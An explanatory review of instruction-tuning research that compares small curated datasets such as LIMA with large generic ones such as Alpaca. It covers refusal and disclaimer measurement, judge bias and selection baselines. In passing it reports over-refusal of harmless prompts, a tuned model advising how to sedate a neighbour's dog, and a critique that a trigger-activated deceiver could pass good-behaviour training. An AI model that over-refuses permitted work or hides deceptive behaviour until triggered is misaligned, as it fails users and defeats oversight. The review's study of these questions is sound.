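# Data curation versus data quantity in instruction tuning: do a few chosen safety examples do more than thousands of generic ones?

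## Instruction data, disclaimers and what a fair comparison needs

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains a language model to answer requests using examples that pair a request with the answer the developers want. Data curation is any deliberate choice about those examples, and researchers have long argued over how far careful choice can replace volume. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a model on 1,000 chosen examples, while in *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used 52,000 that another language model had written.

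A safety example pairs a harmful or sensitive request with the answer the developer wants, which is often a refusal or a warning. The question is whether a few hundred well-chosen safety examples improve a model's alignment (roughly, how well its behaviour matches what people want from it) more than thousands of generic examples on everyday tasks. No known experiment has tested exactly this with equal training on both sides. The closest experiments differ in how they define a disclaimer, what they measure as an improvement, and how much else changed between the two models.

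### From predicting text to answering requests

During pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) by training on an enormous body of text. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as essentially a text-completion model that often struggles to follow instructions. Instruction tuning then continues the same kind of prediction on far less text, except that only the tokens of the answer count towards the error.

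Write $P_i$ for the $i$-th request, $R_i$ for its answer, $r_i^{(j)}$ for the $j$-th token of that answer, $|R_i|$ for the answer's length in tokens and $N$ for the number of examples. The usual training loss is then

$$L(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|}\log p_\theta\!\left(r_i^{(j)} \mid P_i,\, r_i^{(1)},\dots,r_i^{(j-1)}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|R_i|}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to the correct next token. A token that the model rates at 90% adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one that it rates at 50% adds about 0.69. Training adjusts the weights to bring the average down, one batch of examples at a time. Each adjustment is an update, or step, and one run through the whole dataset is an epoch.

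The loss is averaged over tokens, so long answers count more than short ones. Suppose 3% of the examples are refusals of 50 tokens and the rest are helpful answers of 500. The refusals then supply only about 0.3% of the terms in the loss. A category's share of the examples can therefore be quite different from its share of the training signal. Developers can also choose a different loss. Chatterjee and colleagues tried other weightings of request and answer tokens on 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the conventional loss never performed best.

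One generic example is the request "Give three tips for staying healthy," which opens a copy of the Alpaca data on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. The answer is three short lines on diet, exercise and sleep.

For the safety examples in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) randomly selected 2,000 questions from a collection in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo turn each question into an instruction and write a safe response, then reviewed the responses by hand. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide to doing so. The response apologises, says that an AI language model cannot give information that goes against the law, and offers help with something legal instead.

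### Refusals and disclaimers

A refusal declines the request. The burglary answer is a refusal, however polite, because it withholds the guide. A safety disclaimer is a caveat, warning or statement of limits within an answer, whether or not the answer also helps. If the health tips included a line saying that the writer is not a doctor, the example would carry a disclaimer and still give the user everything they asked for.

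The wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether a model has complied. Models sometimes announce a refusal and then supply the material, or agree and then withhold it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore classified answers to harmful requests by whether they delivered all of the requested output, a recognisable part of it, or none. Two of the researchers labelled 100 answers and agreed on every one, and an automated judge matched their labels on 95. Across 3,200 answers from 16 models, 4% were partial, and a yes-or-no count of refusals would have to record each of these as either a refusal or full compliance.

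OpenAI had trained models to take that middle ground a year earlier. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes training models to choose among a direct answer, a refusal that points to alternatives, and a "safe-completion", which gives high-level guidance without operational detail.

Disclaimers are harder to define than refusals. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted a disclaimer only if the answer explicitly said that the model is not a medical professional or is not qualified to give medical advice. Telling the user to consult a physician did not count. By this definition, the share of answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022, when the sample held a single model, to 0.97% in 2025.

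Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, used a five-step scale instead, from no disclaimer, through a general statement of limits, to urgent advice to see a professional. Of 908 answers, 97% told the user to consult a professional. xAI's Grok 3, which appears in both studies, gave no disclaimers when answering the medical questions of Sharma and colleagues, but gave explicit or urgent referrals in 89% of its answers to Reis and colleagues. The difference in definition must explain much of this gap, but it may not explain all of it, because one study used common web searches and the other used patients' accounts of undiagnosed symptoms.

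Filtering training data for disclaimers has the same problem. Sharma and colleagues combined manual review with a search for phrases such as "I am an AI". Such a search would probably also catch the burglary refusal, which opens with a statement that it comes from an AI language model. The filter can therefore mix refusals with helpful answers that carry a caveat, and a model trained on the result may learn to do either.

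A dataset that makes a model add more disclaimers changes the model's output but may not make users safer. *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people make medical decisions with a chatbot's advice, reports only a modest and inconsistent link between disclaimers and users' willingness to seek a second opinion. In a scenario about a rash, the disclaimer did not increase that willingness at all.

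### Four operations, and two opposite filters

A curator can select examples from a larger pool, remove examples from an existing set, rewrite them, or add new ones. Real projects mix these freely. Zhou and colleagues did all four for LIMA:

- They selected highly rated questions and answers from the forum network Stack Exchange.
- They removed answers that were too short, too long or in the first person.
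- They rewrote the openings of articles from the how-to site wikiHow, so that "This article" became "The following answer".
- They added 200 training examples of their own, 13 of which met toxic or malicious requests with a partial or full refusal and a reason.

If the resulting model does well, its success does not reveal which operation deserves the credit.

A dataset's label may not show how the data was changed either. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the cleaned version of Alpaca as the original with problematic examples removed. Yet Hugging Face's *alpaca cleaned* still contains the request for three health tips. Its answer was rewritten to give reasons for each tip, which made it longer as well as changing its content.

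Removing low-rated examples can also change a dataset's mix of subjects. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) kept only the most highly rated examples from samples of two large open datasets. Information-seeking requests fell to 12% of the mixture, from 20% and 25% in the two sources, and results on coding tests got worse. They then relaxed the thresholds and restored about 3,000 examples from the categories that had shrunk. Their larger model's score on one coding test rose from 48.8% to 51.2%, still below the 52.4% from training on the better of the two unfiltered samples.

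"Filtering for disclaimers" can mean keeping the examples that contain disclaimers, to train a more cautious model, or removing them, to train a model that answers directly and without stock phrases. Readers can learn very little from a claim that the filter "improved alignment" unless they also know which examples the researchers kept and what they measured.

A dataset that nobody chose for safety may still contain refusals to filter out. Bianchi and colleagues point out that models trained on ShareGPT, a large collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, inherit some of ChatGPT's guardrails because the data includes its refusals.

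### Three meanings of "better aligned"

Papers on instruction data use "alignment" to mean at least three different results: answers that people prefer, fewer harmful answers, and few refusals of harmless requests. A model can improve on one of these while getting worse on another.

Researchers measure preference by showing a judge two answers to the same request and asking which is better. The win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins. Zhou and colleagues used crowd workers as judges and let them call a tie when neither answer was significantly better. A figure that counts ties as successes will therefore be higher than the share of outright wins. AlpacaEval, a common automated version, uses a language model to compare a model's answers to 805 requests with those of OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. MT-Bench uses 80 two-turn questions, and its judge grades each answer from 1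 to 10. Scores on the same benchmark are not always comparable. Bianchi and colleagues ran only the first 300 AlpacaEval requests with ChatGPT as the judge, whereas Chatterjee and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

Researchers usually measure harm by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. Some instead grade how harmful the answers are. Bianchi and colleagues trained a scoring model on human ratings from 0 (no harm) to 4, and found that it also marked ordinary helpful answers as harmful, apparently because its training data contained only attempts to provoke harm. When they retrained it with helpful examples included, that fault went away and the safety pattern stayed. For one of their test sets, they also counted refusals by checking whether responses opened with "No" or "I am sorry". This rule would miss one of the refusals in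 their own training data, which opens with "As an AI language model".

Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, typically because they resemble harmful ones. The standard test is XSTest, with prompts such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Bianchi and colleagues used 50 safe prompts from an early version of it, and they warn that too much safety data makes models refuse harmless requests like these.

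A model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%, so neither number means much alone. Yuan and colleagues instead grade each answer as safe or unsafe, then grade only the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4, which gives a bare refusal little credit.

Alpaca shows that a model can do well in preference comparisons without being safe. In a blind comparison by its student authors, it won 90 times against 89 for text-davinci-003, the model that had written its training answers. Taori and colleagues said in the same announcement that they had not designed adequate safety measures. Bianchi and colleagues later tuned a model of the same size on 20,000 examples from the cleaned Alpaca set, with no safety data added. They read its first 50 responses to malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe.

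### What a comparison must hold equal

Before crediting a difference to curation, a researcher has to rule out the other possible causes. These are the number of examples, tokens and training steps; the source of the requests; the teacher model (the model that wrote the answers); the length of the answers; the starting model; the random seeds; and the judge.

Most comparisons of small and large datasets go wrong on the amount of training. A hypothetical comparison based on real recipes might train one model on 1,000 examples for 15 epochs and another on 52,000 examples for 3. Zhou and colleagues trained for 15 epochs in batches of 32, though they kept a checkpoint from between the 5th and the 10th. The Alpaca release notes, mirrored in OpenI's *stanford alpaca*, list 3 epochs in batches of 128 for the smaller of two models.

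| | Small set | Large set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct examples | 1,000 | 52,000 | 52 |
| Times the model sees each one | 15 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Total passes | 15,000 | 156,000 | 10.4 |
| Updates, at batches of 32 and 128 | about 469 | about 1,219 | 2.6 |

Depending on the unit, the large run has 52 times, about 10 times or under 3 times as much data. LIMA's answers average roughly 685 tokens, based on the published averages for its sources, so the two runs would train on the same number of answer tokens if the large set's answers averaged 66. The runs differ in data quality, amount of training and repetition, and any of these could explain a better score for either.

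Repeating training examples can by itself have a large effect. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) fixed the number of updates at 51,200 and varied the number of distinct examples. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39% on three tests of mathematics and science when it saw 1,600 examples 32 times each, and 17% when it saw 51,200 examples once each. The researchers drew the small sets at random from the large one, so selection for quality can't explain the gap. Much of it seems to come from learning to finish answers, since models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of theirs, against 89% after 32 epochs. The examples were long reasoning traces, and short refusals may behave differently. Still, a better result from a smaller dataset is clearly not enough to show that the data was well chosen.

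An experiment that compares a few curated examples with many generic ones varies both size and curation, so it cannot isolate the effect of either. Adding a model trained on a random subset of the full set solves most of this problem. The experiment then has three models: one trained on the small curated set, one on a random subset of the same size for the same number of epochs, and one on the full set for the same number of updates. The gap between the first two is the effect of curation, and the gap between the last two is the effect of size and repetition. The random-subset model is the one most often missing from whole-dataset comparisons.

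Selecting data also takes compute. Some methods run a model over every example in the pool, and *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) cites earlier evidence that common methods do worse than random selection when the compute budget includes the selection step.

Selecting examples by their answers also affects which requests stay in the dataset. Kopiczko and colleagues split one teacher model's solutions by whether the final answer was correct, and found that training on the wrong ones often worked as well as training on the correct ones, or better. One explanation they offer is that the wrong solutions belonged to harder problems. Keeping only the best answers may similarly leave a dataset with the easiest questions.

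The teacher can determine whether more training helps or hurts. When Kopiczko and colleagues increased training from 6,400 to 25,600 updates, the best average share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts rose from 55.0% to 66.6% with a strong teacher but fell from 54.0% to 49.5% with a weak one.

Teacher models also differ in how much they write. In the study by Reis and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 215 words and Grok 3 averaged 785 on the same 227 patient queries. Models learn answer length from their training data: Taori and colleagues attributed Alpaca's short answers to the short outputs of text-davinci-003. LIMA's filter, by contrast, discarded Stack Exchange answers of under 1,200 characters. If judges favour longer answers, a length filter can be mistaken for a quality filter.

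The starting model is easier to control. Zhou and colleagues kept it constant by tuning the same 65-billion-parameter model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Yuan and colleagues compared two internal models that differed only in their safety training, and two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, that also differed in architecture, training data and general ability. The two comparisons gave similar results, but only the internal one can isolate the effect of the training method.

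Chance matters more as datasets shrink. A seed fixes the random elements of a run, such as the order of the examples, and with a few hundred examples, differences due to chance may be as large as the effect under study. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) set a good standard in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. At each of five budgets, from 500 to 10,000 examples, they trained three models per method and drew three separate random subsets as the baseline. They also criticise many papers for leaving out the model's score before any tuning, which is needed to tell whether the chosen data helped at all.

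The judge should also be the same for every model, and preferably unrelated to the teacher. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge a bias in their own setup, because OpenAI's moderation tool scored models trained on answers from an OpenAI model. As a check, two of them also compared the models' answers to 50 requests from each of three test sets by hand, without knowing which model had written each answer.

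## Comparisons of whole datasets: a thousand chosen examples against tens of thousands

Before 2023, developers of instruction data mostly tried to collect more of it. FLANv2, which turned older language-processing datasets into requests and answers, had more than 15 million examples. Jha, Havens and colleagues recalled in *LIMIT* (2023) that opinion then shifted within about a year, from favoring tuning on as much data as possible to favoring tuning only on a small, high-quality set. The best-known argument for the small set was LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"), which researchers at Meta and three universities released in May 2023.

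The claim still appears in work from 2026. *Deep Learning for Physicists* presents LIMA's approach as a way to improve generalisation, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* lists the success of small curated sets as a recurring finding.

### LIMA's thousand examples

Of LIMA's 1,000 examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an academic collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted the requests to be as varied as possible and the answers to share one style, that of a helpful assistant.

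Crowd workers then compared the tuned model's answers to 300 test requests with those of five other models. According to the paper's abstract, LIMA's answers were as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this figure combines ties with wins. It lists the two separately and uses a simple statistical model to estimate how often LIMA would win if the workers had to choose.

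| LIMA against | LIMA better | Neither clearly better | Other model better | LIMA's estimated share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (65 billion parameters) | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Google's Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

The objection is fair as a criticism of the abstract. But only the Alpaca row compares two datasets on the same starting model, and there LIMA won twice as often as it lost. The other four rows compare LIMA with companies' models that differ from it in almost every way. One commenter on LessWrong called the critique overstated, partly because GPT-4 was the best model available and so very hard to beat.

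Even the Alpaca row doesn't show why LIMA won, because the two datasets differ in much more than size. Zhou and colleagues tried to separate some of the possible causes with ablations, experiments that change one factor at a time. They tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model on various sets of 2,000 or more examples and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6.

- **Quality:** filtered Stack Exchange answers beat unfiltered ones by about half a point.
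- **Diversity:** filtered Stack Exchange data beat wikiHow data, in which every request is a how-to question.
- **Quantity:** up to 16 times as much filtered Stack Exchange data brought no improvement.

The first result is confounded because the filter also selected for length and style. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Stack Exchange and wikiHow differ in more than variety. In the quantity comparison, adding examples didn't help, but they all came from one source, so the result is weak evidence about what 50,000 examples of many different kinds would do.

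A smaller experiment in the same paper bears more directly on whether a few well-aimed examples can do a lot. LIMA's training set had no multi-turn conversations, and in 6 of 10 live conversations the model lost track of the request within three exchanges. The researchers added 30 sample dialogues and tuned the model again from the start. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The added dialogues were only about 3% of the new training set, but they apparently changed this behaviour a great deal. However, the test was tiny, and the behaviour was unrelated to safety.

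### Thirteen safety examples

LIMA's 13 safety examples were never tested that way. Zhou and colleagues gave the model 30 potentially sensitive requests and judged 80% of its responses safe, including 6 of the 10 responses to requests with malicious intent. The model refused to give a celebrity's address, but it did worse when the bad intent was implicit. For example, when a user angry about a neighbour's barking dog asked what to slip into its food to make it sleep, the model recommended an antihistamine and listed the tablet sizes.

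These figures measure how safe LIMA was, but not how much the 13 examples contributed. Measuring that would require a second model tuned on only the other 987 examples, and the paper reports none. The model may have learned enough about polite, responsible answers in pretraining to decline some of the requests without the 13 examples. The sample is also very small, so 6 safe responses out of 10 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

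*MetaAI* adds two complaints, both of which seem right. LIMA's researchers wrote most of the test requests themselves, so the result depends on how good they were at provoking a model. They also never gave the 30 requests to the other five models, which would have taken a few hours at most and provided a comparison for the 80%. The critique also argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, exists largely to prevent harmful output. A test of which answers people prefer could therefore miss much of what LIMA lacked without RLHF.

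### Does tuning only teach style?

Zhou and colleagues explained their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is true, a small set of examples should be enough for tuning. The model they tuned on a small set did well, and they concluded that this "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

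The success of a small set does not by itself establish the hypothesis, because other explanations predict it too. LIMA's examples held some 750,000 tokens, and the model saw them several times over, which may be enough to teach some real ability. Or the judges may have rewarded a style that is easy to teach and failed to notice missing abilities. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that this line of work shows that shallow methods can align a model to some degree, but not how much of alignment is shallow.

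An, Kim and Kim (2024) ran a more direct test in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. They tuned four models on the answers from Alpaca, LIMA and Dolly without the requests that had prompted them, a method they call response tuning. This trains a model on what an assistant's answers look like, but not on how to match an answer to a request. If the model can follow requests afterwards, it must have learned how during pretraining.

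Models tuned only on answers can, to a large extent, follow instructions. Human raters found 90% of the answers from a 9-billion-parameter model tuned this way acceptable, averaged over the three datasets. After a correction for length, the same model won 40% of comparisons against models tuned normally on full pairs, where 50% would mean parity. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports a similar result from a separate experiment. An answers-only version of Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons against the normally tuned version, while the untuned model won 2.4%.

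Pairing instructions with answers still helped. On requests with several separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after normal tuning on Alpaca and 69% after training on the answers alone (response tuning). Neither version gained knowledge. Across six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model averaged 59.9% before any tuning, 56.2% after normal tuning and 54.1% after response tuning. The hypothesis looks about right, at least for this dataset.

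An and colleagues then added refusals to the training answers, each with a statement of the policy behind it, and again left out the requests. The model still refused harmful requests from several safety test sets at rates approaching those of models trained on full pairs. Presumably it could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the refusals taught it to decline the harmful ones. This could explain why a few safety examples might have a large effect. However, the experiment compares refusals with and without their requests, so it doesn't show how few refusals are enough, or whether thousands of generic examples would have had a similar effect.

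In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) present evidence against the hypothesis, which they call "at best, an over-simplification". They tuned models from three families on growing numbers of examples and scored them on standardised tests. Performance in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step question answering followed a power law, in which each doubling of the data produces the same proportional change, and did not plateau as it had in LIMA. The results differ partly because of the measures used, since ChatGPT's helpfulness grades can level off while the share of correctly solved problems keeps rising.

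Another part comes from vague words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. Let $T$ be a task, $\delta$ a target score and $\theta$ the weights of a model. The complexity of the task, given the model, is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

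which is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program may contain compressed training examples, a small set of new weights or just a prompt. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks which would take a very long program from scratch take only a short one with a pretrained model.

No one can compute the minimum exactly, so the researchers built programs by all three routes and measured their sizes. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and for some of these tasks 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and further training cut that by several orders of magnitude. On this account, pretraining makes the performance possible, and later training greatly shortens the program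 needed to reach it.

A short program can still require a large data-collection effort. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, not the work of finding it. A developer might need to search a very large pool of data to find the few kilobytes that work.

*MetaAI* questions whether imitation can make a model safe at all. The web contains text by harmful and deceptive people, so a pretrained model can continue a text as such a person would. A set of well-behaved examples can't rule this out, because a deceiver who behaves well until some trigger would have written the same examples. A commenter replied that the hypothesis was never meant to rule anything out, and the author conceded that LIMA's standard of "sufficiently" tuned was undefined. The argument does little to separate small sets from large ones, since 52,000 good answers are as consistent with such a deceiver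 as 1,000.

### Filtering Alpaca by score, then by length

LIMA required a lot of manual work. Two months later, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) automated the selection of examples in *AlpaGasus*. They asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each of Alpaca's 52,002 answers from 0 to 5, kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5, and used them to tune the same base models with the same settings as Alpaca. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to four sets of test requests, with each pair shown in both orders because language-model judges tend to favour answers in one position.

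The filtered model won clearly on all four test sets. In a smaller human study, its 13-billion-parameter version won 63 of 160 comparisons, tied 64 and lost 33. Both models went through their data the same number of times, so the filtered model had far less training. Its smaller version trained for 14 minutes instead of 80. The filtered model also beat a model tuned on 9,000 random Alpaca examples, so its advantage didn't come only from using a smaller dataset.

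Quantity still mattered among the selected examples. Chen and colleagues trained on random subsets of 3,000 and 6,000 from the 9,229, and the full selection did best on every test set. Matching the original Alpaca took about 6,000 examples. The filtered model did worse than full Alpaca on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects, scoring 38.8% against 40.9%. Its coding was also worse, because the filter had kept only 85 of the 718 coding examples.

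In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. Llama-2-7B trained on this set beat the same model trained on LIMA in 46.3% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and lost in 28.3%. It also beat the model trained on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT had scored highest. Most of the longest answers had a ChatGPT score of 3.5, so the AlpaGasus filter would have removed them.

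The result is less consistent on other starting models. The table gives scores on MT-Bench and on a later version of AlpacaEval, where OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo has a win rate of 50%.

| Training set | AlpacaEval 2.0: Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | MT-Bench: Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Alpaca (52,000) | 2.74% | 3.90% | 3.42% | 3.74 | 5.40 | 5.35 |
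| Highest-scored 1,000 | 2.69% | 4.87% | 4.91% | 3.63 | 4.70 | 6.06 |
| LIMA (1,000) | 2.74% | 5.64% | 6.76% | 3.95 | 5.18 | 6.18 |
| Longest 1,000 | 3.16% | 4.80% | 7.13% | 3.96 | 5.32 | 5.80 |
| Longest 1,000, rewritten | 6.00% | 8.44% | 11.74% | 4.18 | 6.09 | 6.00 |

The longest answers score higher than LIMA in four of the six columns, in one case by a hundredth of a point. With the 13-billion-parameter model, full Alpaca scores higher on MT-Bench than any of the three unrewritten selections. A cautious reading is that choosing answers by length, without regard to content, worked about as well as careful selection by people or by ChatGPT. Even that makes it hard to attribute LIMA's success to its makers' skill at choosing examples.

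The last row has the biggest gains. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo criticise each of the 1,000 long answers and write a better one, which nearly doubled the win rate of the smaller Llama model. Rewriting the answers helped much more here than selecting them, but it also changed the teacher model from text-davinci-003, which had written the originals, to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### What a preference for length can explain

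Because language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, Zhao and colleagues checked whether their training set had won only by teaching the model to write longer ones. Their model's answers were about as long as those of the LIMA-tuned model, so length is unlikely to explain its win over that model. The researchers also required the models tuned on full Alpaca and on the highest-scored examples to write at least 150 tokens per answer, and both judges, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, still preferred the model tuned on long answers.

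Forcing a model past its natural stopping point may only make it ramble, so this check is weaker evidence than it seems. A fairer check used prompts to make the models' answers similar in length. With Mistral-7B, the model tuned on long answers averaged 184 tokens, against 197 for the model tuned on full Alpaca, and it still won. Human evaluators, who were told to ignore length, preferred it to the full-Alpaca model in 71% of 425 judgments. They did not compare it with LIMA or the ChatGPT selection.

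A crude bias towards length is probably only part of the explanation, since long answers also tend to be more detailed and better organised, which people like too. "High quality" in these studies therefore largely means detailed and well organised, which is a poor guide to safety. Refusals are usually short, so a filter that keeps the longest answers would probably discard most of them, and a judge that rewards detail could mark down a model for declining. Adding a caveat to a helpful answer makes it longer, so the same bias might favour it without making anyone safer. Zhao and colleagues did not test any of this, and they say that they left safety aside.

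### When judges and benchmarks disagree

*MetaAI* also criticized LIMA's makers for running no standard benchmarks. A LessWrong commenter defended them, arguing that human judgment is generally better than benchmarks, whose questions may have leaked into training data. Jha and colleagues ran such benchmarks later in 2023. They tuned two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on LIMA and on two larger datasets, Instruct-v1 (59,300 examples) and Instruct-v3 (56,200 examples). They tested each model on 34 conventional benchmarks, mostly with short or multiple-choice answers, and also had GPT-4 choose the better of two open-ended answers.

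The two measures gave opposite results. Both LIMA models scored lower on the benchmarks than the models tuned on the larger sets, and the 30-billion-parameter LIMA model was especially weak in reading comprehension. But GPT-4 preferred that model to the one tuned on Instruct-v3 60.7% of the time. GPT-4 also preferred LIMA models when the test requests came from the Instruct-v3 set, so the preference was not only due to test requests that resembled LIMA's training data.

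Size had little to do with the benchmark results. A random 5,000 examples from Instruct-v1 did as well as the whole set, and for Instruct-v3 a random 1,000 were enough. The large sets had won because their examples resembled the tests. In preference comparisons, however, the 30-billion-parameter LIMA model won 79.5% of the time against the model tuned on the random 1,000, but only 60.7% against the model tuned on the full set. The other 55,000 examples therefore seem to have improved the responses in ways that didn't show up in the benchmark scores.

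Combining the sets worked better than using either one alone. The smaller model, tuned on LIMA plus 5,000 Instruct-v1 examples, nearly matched the full Instruct model on the benchmarks, and GPT-4 preferred it to the LIMA-only model 65.1% of the time. For the larger model, the figure was 46.7%.

Jha and colleagues trained each model only once, did not let the judge, GPT-4, call a tie, and did not check whether it was simply choosing the longer answer. The study also does not address safety. Most of Instruct-v1 comes from a collection that Anthropic built to train helpful and harmless assistants, but Instruct-v1's makers deliberately kept only the helpful exchanges.

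### From a 98% cut to a 14% cut

By 2025, the datasets being compared were much larger. Djuhera and colleagues compared Tulu, a mixture of about 940,000 examples that leans towards mathematics, coding and factual questions, with SmolTalk, which has about 1.1 million and leans towards conversation. They used the same starting model and training settings throughout, which few earlier comparisons had done, and scored every model on 14 benchmarks.

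The researchers had another language model rate each request and each answer in Tulu and SmolTalk, then applied their relaxed quality filter to both datasets in full. The resulting dataset, TuluTalk, has 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tulu and 27% fewer than SmolTalk.

| Starting model | Tulu | SmolTalk | TuluTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.32% | 51.38% | 51.62% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 35.16% | 35.49% | 35.89% |

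TuluTalk has the best average on both models, but it leads SmolTalk by only 0.24 points on the larger model and 0.40 on the smaller, and a different random seed might reverse that. Tulu, which has the lower average of the two source datasets, still led in coding on the larger model. In a pilot with about a tenth of the data, the filtered mixtures scored lower overall than the unfiltered SmolTalk sample on both models. The safest reading is that careful filtering removed a fair amount of data without lowering average performance, and perhaps raised it slightly.

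This is a much more modest claim than LIMA's. LIMA was 98% smaller than Alpaca and AlpaGasus 82% smaller, and TuluTalk is still about 800 times the size of LIMA. Part of the reason may be that there was less bad data to remove, since developers had already filtered both sources and the raters found more than 80% of the requests in each to be good or excellent. The goal had also changed. A thousand examples can give a model a pleasant manner, but the 14 benchmarks test mathematics, coding and exact compliance with instructions, and Raghavendra and colleagues had found that more data kept improving these skills.

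None of the 14 assesses how a model handles harmful requests. Djuhera and colleagues did run an automatic safety check on the training data, and 97% of Tulu and 99% of SmolTalk passed. The safety labels had almost no correlation with the quality ratings, so filtering these sets for quality does little to filter them for safety.

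## Selection methods tested against random samples of the same size

A curated subset can match the full dataset because the full dataset held more examples than training required. To show that its selection helped, a method has to beat a random sample of the same size.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested selection against random sampling on examples of step-by-step reasoning in Greek. They scored each example for signs of real reasoning, such as backtracking and checking, then trained models on the whole pool, the top-scored quarter and a random quarter.

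| Training examples | Choice | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 62,562 | All | 69.5 |
| 15,607 | Highest scores | 69.5 |
| 15,607 | Random | 69.0 |

Without the last row, careful selection would have appeared to work. The researchers had predicted that the chosen examples would beat the random ones by more than 2 points. In their earlier results, smaller sets had also seemed to work better, but those sets came from different versions of the corpus, and the pattern did not hold in the new comparison.

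The result doesn't show that selection had no effect, because chance can move these scores by much more than half a point. When the researchers trained one configuration three times and changed only the random seed, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They estimate the number of runs needed for each condition as

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, here about 4.4 points. The two $z$ values, 1.96 and 1.28, allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. By this formula, detecting the predicted 2-point lead would take about 100 runs per condition. The researchers could not afford even the 11 that their largest effect required.

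*Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) compares selection methods at the same subset size, changing only which examples are chosen. The paper warns that its scores are harder to compare across subset sizes, because each model trains for one epoch and a larger subset means more updates.

### Difficulty, ratings and gradients

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) measures how little a request helps a model predict the answer. It uses perplexity (PPL), the exponential of the average loss per token. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens,

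$$\mathrm{IFD}(x,y)=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}=\exp\left\{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\right\}$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the rise in the log-probability of the $t$-th token when the model can see the request. If the average loss is 2.0 without the request and 1.5 with it, the score is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61. The method keeps the highest scores below 1, on the theory that the model has most to learn from them. It discards scores of 1 or more, because there the request gives no help at all.

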